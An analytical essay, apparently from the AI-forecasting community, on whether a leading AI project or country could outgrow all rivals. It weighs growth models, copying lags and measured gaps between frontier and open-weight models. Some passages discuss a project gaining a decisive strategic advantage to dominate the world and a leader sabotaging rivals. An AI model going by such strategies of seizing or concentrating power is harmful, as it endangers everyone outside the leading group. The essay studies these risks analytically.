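Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for this to happen. In his example, the leader's output is 50% larger than the follower's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth of about 3% a year. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader's output is then 128 times the follower's, or over 99% of the two countries' combined output.

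This calculation is right if output doubles every two years for at least 14 years. It does not fit the hyperbolic curve that Davidson plots, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. On that curve, with a lag of 14 years and a latest doubling of two years, the leader produces 1 + 14/2 = 8 times as much as the follower, or about 89% of their combined output. To pass 99%, the leader's latest doubling would have to take about seven weeks. Davidson thinks it plausible that an economy near the limits of technology could double in a matter of weeks, so his conclusion could still hold, but it would require much faster growth.

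The assumption of isolation matters more. Under the equation, an economy one-eighth the size of another grows at one-eighth the rate. Britain and the United States differ in size by about that much, yet Davidson describes their recent growth as roughly exponential, with a stable ratio between them. The equation would describe countries after AGI only if each depended on its own output for growth far more than countries do now. Davidson drops the isolation assumptions later in the essay. Allowing for trade, he concludes that the leader would need to start with more than half of world output, and he finds the spread of technology between countries the most convincing objection. He tentatively thinks the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

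The historical record gives the argument partial support. Roodman fitted a model of accelerating growth, with random shocks, to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model fits the long-run pattern well, and its median date for infinite output is 2047. But growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts from earlier history. The data also treat the world as one economy, so they suggest that a larger world economy has tended to grow faster but don't show that a large country pulls away from smaller ones.

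### Acceleration that does not lead to infinity

Output will not become infinite. Roodman points out that models of this kind treat innovations as infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly, whereas real innovations take time to adopt. The way growth departs from the hyperbolic curve matters a lot to a follower.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that when AI systems help to build better AI systems, growth can keep accelerating without being hyperbolic. In one of his examples, a capability measure grows at 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%. If the pattern continues, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stays finite at every date.

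A follower six months behind on that path trails by a factor of about 220 after a year. On a hyperbolic path with the same growth rate at that moment, it would trail by a factor of only 8. If the leader had been growing at that rate throughout the lag, the factor would be about 1,300. All three cases have the same current growth rate and lag, but they differ in how long ago growth became fast.

Applying these ratios to AI capability requires care, because they depend on how capability is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A six-month lag is the same on either scale, but whether the lagging program is half as good depends on the scale. Shares of output and resources don't have this problem.

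Ord's main argument concerns generation time, which is the time a system needs to design, train and test its successor. If generation time has a minimum, only a limited number of improvements can fit into any period, so capability can't become infinite at a finite date, however large each improvement is. He thinks a minimum is very likely because some steps can only be shortened so far. If each generation then improves capability by a constant proportion, growth accelerates until generation time reaches its minimum, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally flattens out. Ord also expects faster self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

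If growth settles at a steady rate instead of heading towards infinity, most of the followers' loss can still come after it settles. Suppose the leader's output follows the hyperbolic curve until it is growing fast enough to double every month, and then continues to double monthly. A follower with a one-year lag is behind by a factor of about 9 when the acceleration ends, 58 three months later, 330 after six months and 4,096 after a year, where the factor stays. Christiano's humans would have 91% of output when the AI's growth stopped accelerating, 63% three months later, 23% after six months and 2.4% after a year.

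## Whether copying speeds up along with growth

If the leader's output doubles every month, a follower that stays one year behind loses almost all of its economic share. But an economy growing that fast would do most things faster, and that might include copying. If the lag shrank in proportion to the doubling time, the follower would lose no share.

### The steps in a lag

To copy a production method, a follower has to notice it, understand it, obtain the tools and inputs, build the plant and learn to run it well. AI could speed up all of these steps, but probably not equally.

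Rivals can quickly notice what the leader makes if the leader sells or advertises it. Forethought's essay mentions o1, a model that OpenAI announced with a graph showing how its performance improved as it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to reproduce. Rivals have much less to notice when the leader uses a process only inside its own factories, and better AI would not necessarily help them.

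Understanding is mostly mental work, so it may speed up the most. The follower can take a robot apart, or train its own AI on the output of a model that the leader sells access to. Understanding still takes some calendar time if the follower has to run physical experiments, such as testing whether a part wears out.

Tools and inputs can be harder to get than knowledge. Davidson and Kokotajlo discussed whether the company with the best AI could quickly copy ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. Davidson argued that an AI company trying to bypass ASML and buy from its suppliers would lose many months, because ASML's factories were built up from many years of those suppliers' output. Hackers also can't reach some of ASML's know-how, which is in employees' heads or on computers with no internet connection. Kokotajlo thought that a company with superhuman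 AI could pay the suppliers enough to build its own machines in under six months.

An economy can't double every month unless it also builds quickly, even though building looks like the step of copying with the most obvious minimum time. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, a 2026 essay about how AI-driven growth might reach poor countries, lists power, factories and logistics among the parts of the economy that have never moved at software speed. But if new factories took six months from order to opening, those opening today would have been ordered when the economy was one sixty-fourth of its present size. Each factory would then have to make the equipment for about 44 more every month, which seems very unlikely. If the leader really is doubling monthly, it has probably found ways to build in weeks, and a follower that has copied those methods can do the same.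 The follower's first few plants will take longer, because it has to build them with its old machines.

Learning to use a method well has often been the slowest step in copying it. American factories took about forty years to switch to electric motors, largely because they had to reorganise the work around them. AI could shorten this step by training the staff or running the plant itself, but some faults show up only once a plant is running. People may also insist on approving important changes, which takes time however fast the AI works.

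### A lag with a fixed part and a proportional part

A simple model separates the time that shrinks from the time that doesn't. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from measurements:

τ = τ0 + cT

Here τ0 is the calendar time that copying takes however fast the economy grows, and cT is the part that shrinks in proportion to the doubling time T. Dividing by T gives the lag in doublings:

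n = τ0/T + c

The table uses τ0 = 2 months and c = 0.25. The last two columns show the shares that two groups would settle at if growth sped up, starting from the shares they hold when output doubles every 25 years.

| Doubling time (T) | Lag (τ) | Lag in doublings (n) | Group that had 50% | Group that had 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 years | 77 months | 0.26 | 50% | 99.0% |
| 1 year | 5 months | 0.42 | 47% | 98.9% |
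| 3 months | 2.75 months | 0.92 | 39% | 98.4% |
| 1 month | 2.25 months | 2.25 | 20% | 96.1% |

The follower copies 34 times faster in the bottom row than in the top one, and its odds still fall to a quarter of what they were. All of this loss comes from the two fixed months. As before, the extra loss depends only on the change in n, and c cancels out of that change:

extra loss factor = 2^(τ0/T_new − τ0/T_old)

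A follower with c = 3 would lose no more from the acceleration than one with c = 0.25. But when output doubles every month, each additional month in τ0 halves the follower's odds.

Lags measured during slow growth provide very little information about τ0. In the top row, the fixed part is two of the 77 months. An economist who measured a 77-month lag in that economy could not tell whether two of those months were fixed or all of them. If all of them were fixed, a follower in an economy that doubled every month would be 77 doublings behind instead of 2.25. To separate the two parts, the economist would have to compare lags across periods or industries with different rates of progress.

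The model also assumes that the follower's work speeds up as much as the leader's economy does, which may be wrong if only the leader has advanced AI.

### Falling machine costs

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) gives an economic argument for the proportional part, deriving a lag from the cost of machines. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a person. Machine costs fall at the same rate everywhere, but a poorer country has cheaper labour, and machines cost more to run there because of more expensive credit, unreliable power or a shortage of engineers. Firms there therefore wait until machine costs have fallen further.

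The accompanying essay gives a stylised example. A robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It would replace a worker who earns $65,000 in Seattle, or one who earns $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The robot saves money in Seattle once its cost drops below $65,000, but in Lilongwe only once it drops below $2,000, five halvings later. Lilongwe is therefore 15 years behind if robot costs halve every three years, and 15 months behind if they halve every three months.

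In general, if machine costs halve every h years and the ratio of machine cost to labour cost is R times worse for the follower than for the leader:

lag = h × log2(R)

Latham-Proença takes ten years as the central lag. If costs halve every three years, a follower ten years behind has a cost ratio about ten times worse. He points out that wages overstate the real gap, since workers on very low wages often produce less per year. If h and the economy's doubling time shrink together, the lag measured in doublings of the economy stays the same, as with the term cT.

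The essay's calculator doesn't make full use of this result, because it lets the user set the lag and the length of the AI takeoff separately. In its central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, and a country that receives the same boost ten years late ends up with about 20% of the income it would have had with no lag. In the underlying model, the lag and the length of the takeoff both depend on how fast machine costs fall. If costs fell three times as fast, the takeoff would last five years instead of 15, the lag would shrink from ten years to 3.3, and the late country would keep about 59% of that income. A user who shortens the takeoff but leaves the lag at ten years is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the follower's cost disadvantage has become much larger.

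R could become larger. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI* predicts that investors will move capital to the fast-growing countries, which would raise interest rates in poor countries relative to rich ones. Each doubling of R adds one more halving time to the lag. The formula covers only the date when a machine becomes profitable. Latham-Proença notes that installing machines, reorganising firms and using the new equipment intensively all add to the lag, and those are the steps most likely to have a minimum duration that faster growth can't shorten.

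*The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI* also discusses whether AI could speed up its own spread. For example, a chemical plant in Nigeria that can't find enough chemical engineers might run with an AI's help. The essay presents this as a reason for hope, but one that probably wouldn't outweigh costly machines, low wages, missing infrastructure and the more physical nature of work in poor countries. I would add that these obstacles apply much less to a rival such as China, or to a second AI company, than to Malawi.

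### Kokotajlo's argument from industrial leads

The case for a mostly fixed lag goes back to Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted Christiano's forecast of a soft takeoff, 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, but still put the chance that a single project would get far enough ahead to be able to dominate the world at 30% or more. Many people took the forecast to mean that no project could get that far ahead.

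He began with war, claiming that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country of the day could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Fighter planes could shoot down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. A commenter objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be right.

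He reasoned that if a lead of 30 years was enough then, 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and 0.3 years when it is 100 times faster. On this reasoning, the required lead stays constant when measured in doublings.

The next part of his argument was that copying would not speed up to match. Leaks and spying depend on people, who would still work in companies and governments much like today's, so he expected them to increase only a little. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years could therefore last. In his scenario the leading project is a year ahead at first, and spying, sales and leaks reduce this to six months. By then, he wrote, six months is worth 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. (At 10 to 100 times industrial speed it would be worth 5 to 50 years, so his figures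 need progress to be about three times faster still.)

Kokotajlo's 30-year figure refers to weapons, not output. If output doubles every 25 years, a 30-year lead makes an economy only 2.3 times larger than it would otherwise be. Another commenter pointed out that the figure also depends on starting size. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, so it would need about 17 doublings to match the rest. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor guide to who can take over, since Cortés arrived in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and ruled the region three years later.

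### Leads in ideas and leads in time

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that such a lead would probably last, because he had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. How much this matters depends on how many of the leader's ideas stay secret.

His comparison with two cars on a motorway ramp shows when a lead in time lasts. Suppose the leading project has 1,000 ideas, its rival has 900, and each adds 10% a year, all from its own secret research. The rival is about a year behind. When the leader has 10,000 ideas, the rival has 9,000. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 1,000, but the rival now finds ideas ten times faster, so it is still about a year behind.

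Now suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries. Kokotajlo likens these to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. In the first year the leader gains 90 public ideas and 10 of its own, while the rival gains the same 90 and 9 of its own, so the gap grows by one idea. If the proportions stay the same, the gap is only 126 ideas by the time the leader has 10,000. The rival is then gaining about 1,000 a year, so it is less than seven weeks behind.

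| When the leader has 10,000 ideas | Rival's ideas | Rival's lag | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All new ideas secret | 9,000 | about 1 year | 11% |
| 90% of new ideas public | 9,874 | about 6.5 weeks | 1.3% |

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the 20th century, if the leader makes only a small part of the general progress. He thought a company might still keep such a lead if 30% of the strategically important research took place inside it when the takeoff began. In the example above, if the leader produced 30% of its new ideas itself and the remaining 70% were public, the rival's lag would fall to about ten weeks.

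One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo said "maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". In the 90% case, the lead in ideas does grow slightly, from 100 to 126. If a hundred secret weapons designs are decisive regardless of what else the rival knows, the correction doesn't help the rival much. The correction still holds for economic share, because share depends on the ratio between the two parties, and that ratio moves towards one.

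The rival in this example catches up because most ideas reach both projects at the same moment, not because it copies faster. Secret ideas can still take as long to leak as before. In the discussion of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reader suggested that theft and leaks would speed up less than technology does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor, but was no longer sure that it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

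### Whether a leader can afford secrecy

How much of the leader's progress stays secret depends partly on money. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that AI projects would not come under much more pressure to earn money quickly. DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company covered the losses.

Christiano disagreed, arguing that companies let others use their technology because customers' payments fund more research. A project that refuses to sell has less money than competitors that do, and soon has worse technology too. If its technology were so good that this didn't matter, it could take over the world simply by selling products. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as growth sped up.

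Kokotajlo answered that Christiano was right about the long run, but that investors and rich parent companies can support a project for years. In a fast-growing economy, however, a fixed budget can become a much smaller share of output within a few years. Suppose a project has a fixed annual budget that starts out equal to 1% of world output. After three years, it is still 0.92% of world output if the economy doubles every 25 years, but only 0.125% if it doubles every year. Kokotajlo came to accept a version of this point, writing that people who could afford such a project one year would be "paupers by comparison" with those who could fund AI research the next.

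He then suggested that a government could pay instead, by taxing the whole economy to fund a project that used every public idea and published none of its own. Tax revenue grows with the economy, so the project's budget would too. I find this the more convincing of his two answers, although it moves the argument from companies to states.

Wei Dai proposed that a company could earn money without giving up its secrets by selling the use of its AI and keeping the code to itself, much as Google sells access to its search engine without revealing how it ranks pages. Sales would still shorten the lag in copying whatever the product reveals, because a customer who buys a robot can dismantle it, and one who pays for an AI's answers can use them as training data.

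Davidson expects most of the pressure to favor selling AI abroad. American AI companies would compete for foreign customers, since most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. A ban on these sales would cost the companies a lot of revenue and might send their customers to Chinese rivals. The government would have to accept a smaller economy in the short run to gain a larger economic share later. Davidson is unsure whether any country would make the effort needed.

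### Whether followers have comparable AI

Kokotajlo and Davidson debated the speed of copying in 2025, after Davidson published his essay. Kokotajlo still held that leaking, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed, so even if China's economy were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would need about as long as they do now to take a Chinese product apart and work out how to make it. He also expected less spying, because no human would know the important secrets and no human spy could join a company staffed by AI.

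Davidson replied that an economy growing 100 times faster would also ship goods and adopt new products 100 times faster. He thought technology spreads much less through spying and hacking than through selling and publishing. His main point was that copying is also design work, but with clues to start from. If AI makes designing from scratch 100 times faster, it is hard to see why it would speed up designing from clues by less.

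Davidson had assumed that the leader and the followers both had very capable AI, while Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leader had it and the followers relied on people. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up by almost as much as invention if Germany, France and Brazil each had a superhuman AI workforce, but he didn't expect them to have one in time.

The lag model can show how much this matters. With the numbers used earlier, a follower working at today's speed needs 75 months for the part of copying that can be accelerated, plus two fixed months. Let s be how many times faster than today it does the first part:

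τ = 2 months + (75 months / s)

If the leader's output doubles every month instead of every 25 years, the leader grows 300 times faster. The table shows the outcome for followers that speed up by different amounts.

| Follower's speed-up in copying (s) | Lag | Lag in doublings | Final share of a group that had 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (unaided people) | 77 months | 77 | almost nothing |
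| 3 | 27 months | 27 | less than 0.001% |
| 10 | 9.5 months | 9.5 | 14% |
| 100 | 2.75 months | 2.75 | 95% |
| 300 (same as the leader) | 2.25 months | 2.25 | 96% |

The top two rows are exaggerated, since growth would hit physical limits long before 27 monthly doublings, but the pattern is still useful. If a follower's copying speeds up a third as much as the leader's growth, the follower does almost as well as one that keeps pace fully, because the two fixed months then make up most of its lag. A follower whose copying speeds up only a thirtieth as much loses most of its share.

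Davidson's scenario had the United States reaching superhuman AI first and China following six months later, with European firms using both countries' systems. Kokotajlo thought a six-month gap would be enormous during an intelligence explosion. He based his estimate on *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write and described as an "extremely unconfident best guess". In that scenario, when the leader's algorithmic progress is 100 times faster than normal, the AI of a project six months behind has not yet reached the level of the best human researchers. Later, by his rough reading, AI speeds up the leader's research about 100 times more than it speeds up the follower's.

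Davidson estimated that six months of the same kind of explosion would amount to about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He thought that might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are smarter by perhaps twice the gap between a median expert and a top one. He called this a much bigger advantage than the United States has had over China in the past 70 years, and agreed that German firms relying on Chinese AI might well reverse-engineer too slowly to catch up.

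Both estimates are about research in general, and neither is a measurement. Kokotajlo noted that the speed of reverse engineering could be different. But copying would have to be far easier than research to make up for a 100-fold gap. In the model, a follower that copies 100 times more slowly than the leader could reduce its lag to three doublings only if c fell from 0.25 to 0.01. That may be possible for a digital product that the follower can query as often as it likes, but it seems hard to achieve for a robot factory.

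Kokotajlo added that a follower's copy would probably be obsolete by the time it was ready, even if copying took only a month or two. I think the delay already accounts for this loss. A follower two months behind a leader that doubles monthly always uses outdated machines, but those machines also double every month, so its output relative to the leader's stays at a quarter of what it would be with no lag. Obsolescence would do more harm if it made old products worthless rather than just less productive, as might happen with weapons.

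A follower may not need its own AI if it can rent the leader's. Davidson considered three cases. If two American projects were closely matched, competition might lead them to sell German firms AI good enough to copy American products. A project that only rented out its AI, and left other American firms to develop new products with it, would also gain from selling to those firms' German competitors. But a single project that developed the new technology itself would have good reason to stop customers from using its AI to copy that technology. Kokotajlo expected something like the third case, with the leader keeping its best AI for itself and selling the second best.

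They also disagreed about what happens when the software explosion ends. Improvements in AI software must slow down eventually, and Davidson argued that followers would then soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If the physical economy still had years of fast growth left, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the software explosion to overlap with the fast physical growth, so that the leader could have more than half of the world's useful output before a follower closed a six-month gap. Davidson doubted that physical capital would be doubling in under three months so soon after the software explosion.

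Kokotajlo accepted that followers would eventually catch up if the leader left them alone, but he doubted that it would. A leader that expected a rival to match its AI in six months could use that time to slow the rival down through sabotage, lobbying, or persuading its government to merge the rival's computers into the leader's own project. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that a leader might be able to block rivals for years.

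## How short doubling times could become, and how far behind AI followers are

World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Forethought's essay gives a doubling time of roughly 30 years for individual countries. Nobody can measure how fast an economy with advanced AI would grow, so estimates rest on models and judgement. The lag between AI developers is easier to measure, and several organisations now publish figures for it.

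### Why growth might speed up

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the same historical estimates as Roodman. In those estimates, world economic growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the doubling time fell from about 2,300 years to 230 and then to 23.

Davidson's explanation is a feedback loop. New ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century because families in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. If AI could replace people in both production and research, output could again buy more workers, in the form of chips and robots.

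Adding machines can't sustain fast growth on its own while people have to run them. A factory that doubles its machines but not its staff soon has idle machines. Today's economies therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If machines could also staff the factories, reinvesting far more would be profitable.

Davidson called growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year, which means it doubles in about 2.6 years or less. He thought this was plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

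### A yearly doubling with today's methods

The most detailed recent estimate is higher than Davidson's threshold. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder estimates how fast an economy could expand if AI did all the work and production methods otherwise stayed the same. Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that robots would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks. To estimate a growth rate, he uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that record the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Together they show roughly how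 much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs it takes to build more of everything, including the robots. He then applies John von Neumann's method for calculating the maximum rate at which such a system can expand, and finds that it could double about once a year.

The result changes little when he makes the assumptions less favourable. Chips and robots make up so little of total output that a tenfold rise in their cost hardly matters. With construction delays included, the economy still doubles in well under two years. If it reinvests only half of its output and consumes the rest, it doubles every 20 months. An economy that gave up fossil fuels at today's costs would need closer to two years.

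Binder considers his estimate conservative because it leaves out new technology and relies on the methods of 2017, which engineers designed around human workers. But it is a maximum for an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, materials and energy production, and today's economy would first have to become one. In his model of that transition, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two more.

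The tables also average over whole industries, so they can't show whether growth depends on a single supplier. ASML is a tiny part of the machinery sector, but the most advanced chips depend on its machines. A bottleneck like this could delay growth for years even if steel and power were plentiful.

Binder's figure is close to Davidson's estimate of about a year for physical capital soon after AGI. Davidson's suggestion that doublings might take only weeks near the limits of technology is much more speculative, because it concerns machines nobody has designed. Binder discussed the upper limits on growth after AGI in an interview with Forethought, which covered thermodynamics and the fastest-reproducing organisms. Some bacteria double in about 20 minutes, so physics permits very fast self-copying, but it is unknown whether an industrial economy could come anywhere near that rate.

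### Why most economists expect much less

Few economists forecast anything like this. In a survey that Davidson cites, experts on average expected world income per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and every one of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. Davidson points out that the organisers showed the experts only twentieth-century data, and neither mentioned advanced AI nor asked about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what they would expect if AI could do nearly all work.

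The economist Benjamin Jones, in a review of Davidson's 2021 report, thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth rose tenfold between 1400 and 1900, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise has a precedent. Jones answered that the ratio depends on the starting figure. If growth was close to zero for most of history, the ratio is close to infinite, but nobody would take that as evidence that infinite growth is possible. He thought history supports only the claim that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

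Davidson accepted part of this, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out growth of 3%.

Jones also asked what 30% annual growth would involve. After 25 years people would be about 1,000 times richer (compounding at exactly 30% gives about 700), whereas Americans are now about 100 times richer than people at the edge of starvation. New equipment would have to replace old equipment every few years, and the owners of the old equipment would resist, as would workers whose skills had lost their value. Most countries do not yet make full use of existing technology.

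Jones's main objection concerns bottlenecks. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet farming has shrunk from about half of the American economy to a few per cent. When one activity becomes very productive, its products become cheap, and spending shifts to the things that are still hard to produce. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Jones expects AI to have a similar effect. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not shorten anyone's commute. Research might face a similar problem, because an AI that needed a larger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for someone to build one.

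How tightly bottlenecks bind depends on how easily people can substitute one kind of product for another. Jones calculated that if AI made half of all tasks infinitely productive, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated a fourfold rise. His figure follows from a standard formula, in which *a* is the fraction of tasks that become infinitely productive and σ is the elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one product can replace another, here below 1):

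output multiplies by (1 − a)^(−σ/(1−σ))

With a = ½ and σ = ⅔, the value Davidson used, output quadruples. With σ = ½ it only doubles, and σ would have to be about 0.37 to get Jones's 50% gain. Small differences in σ, which economists can't measure precisely, therefore lead to very different forecasts.

Binder answers the bottleneck argument differently. If people must still do one task in 20, everyone whose task has been automated can move to that one, so production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. He expects someone to have automated the last task by then. This requires that people can retrain quickly enough and that adding workers speeds up the remaining task.

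Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Jones writes about GDP, which values goods at their prices, and those prices would collapse if robots made everything. Binder counts physical output and deliberately does not convert it into GDP. Steel, power plants and robots could double every year while GDP grew far more slowly, because people would spend most of their money on the few things machines couldn't supply. Physical output is probably the better measure for the strategy-stealing argument, because a group's influence over the future depends more on how much energy and machinery it controls than on the prices of services such as haircuts.

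Binder's answers on physical limits are fairly strong. Mining makes up about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only slightly. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, but electricity could replace it.

Binder and Davidson both doubt that political resistance could stop an acceleration for good. If one region let robots run its economy, it would soon be much richer than its neighbours, which would then have to follow or lose share. A rule that slows only one economy lengthens its lag, whereas slowing every economy lengthens the doubling time, so that followers lose less share for a given lag.

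*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reaches a conclusion close to Davidson's. It examines nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. It finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that nobody should yet be highly confident that explosive growth will happen.

Jones and Davidson disagreed less than it had seemed. Jones wrote that a limited period of 30% growth, "like a decade", is more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, and Davidson agreed that the longer such growth lasts, the less plausible it becomes. A short boom limits how much a follower can lose. If bottlenecks stop the boom once output has quadrupled, a follower that misses all of it falls behind by only a factor of four. A group that began with 99% of output and missed the boom would still have 96%. If the boom instead reached Binder's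 20-fold growth before stopping, the group would have 83%.

### How far behind the leading AI models their rivals are

If AI causes growth to accelerate, how late a follower starts will depend partly on when it gets AI as good as the leader's. Published measurements of this lag mostly compare closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

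Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. It scored models with an index that combines results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date.

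"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When they instead required it to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months.

The gap in scores also suggests a lag of more than four months. The open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI's trend, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. OpenAI took over eight months to make a similar gain, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

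There is no single right way to turn scores into months of lag, because new models appear at irregular intervals and rarely have equal scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three methods. Suppose a new model beats one that led the field eight months ago, but not one that took the lead five months ago. The first two methods compare it with one of these models, which overstates the lag if they use the older one and understates it if they use the newer one. The third, which scaling01 prefers, fits a smooth trend to each group of models and measures the time between the trends.

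Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Leading companies also sometimes keep their best models to themselves. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that appears to be four months behind is really seven months behind.

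The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag on cybersecurity alone. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also Chinese, was five months behind on those tasks. The 7-month figure comes from long exercises on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older.

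V4-Pro did worse on the long exercises than the range suggests, falling short of a model that was seven months older and not among the leaders even when it came out. AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. But building and running a factory is more like a long exercise than a short test, so the larger lag may be more relevant to production. AISI also warns that its results don't cover abilities outside cybersecurity and don't show whether open-weight models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models made in April 2026.

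Later assessments mostly point to the upper end of AISI's range. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in July about Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

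*Open-weight models*, a page collecting Epoch AI's work on the subject, lists two newer estimates. In September 2026, open-weight models were about 7 months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. In October, the best of them, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity.

Comparisons between countries overlap with comparisons between open-weight and closed models, since most leading open-weight models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

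Stanford University's annual AI Index gives a very different impression. Business Today (2026) quotes it as saying that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. But a percentage difference in scores doesn't measure how many months one model is behind another. The report itself (Stanford HAI, 2026) also gives ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449. On a chess-style scale, a 54-point lead means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. That is a small lead, but both models answer many everyday questions well, so a model that is seven months behind on difficult work can look nearly equal on those questions.

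A lag of four months is therefore at the low end of the evidence, and six or seven months is probably a better estimate for difficult tasks. These measurements don't show how the lag would change if AI progress became much faster, because Epoch's index has risen at a steady rate throughout the recent period.

### Four months in doublings

The apparent size of a four-month lag depends on what is doubling. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in 50% of attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. In mid-2026, AISI and Anthropic both estimated that horizons were doubling about every four months, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

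| What doubles | Doubling time | Doublings in four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon of the best AI models | about 4 months | about 1 |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2024 to 2025 | about 7 months | about 0.6 |
| World output | 20 to 30 years | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Only the last row measures a loss of economic share. A follower four months behind has models that can manage tasks half as long, but it doesn't necessarily produce half as much. If most of the work in an economy is short tasks, the follower may produce nearly as much as the leader. If the valuable work is long projects that its models can't finish, its AI may add very little.

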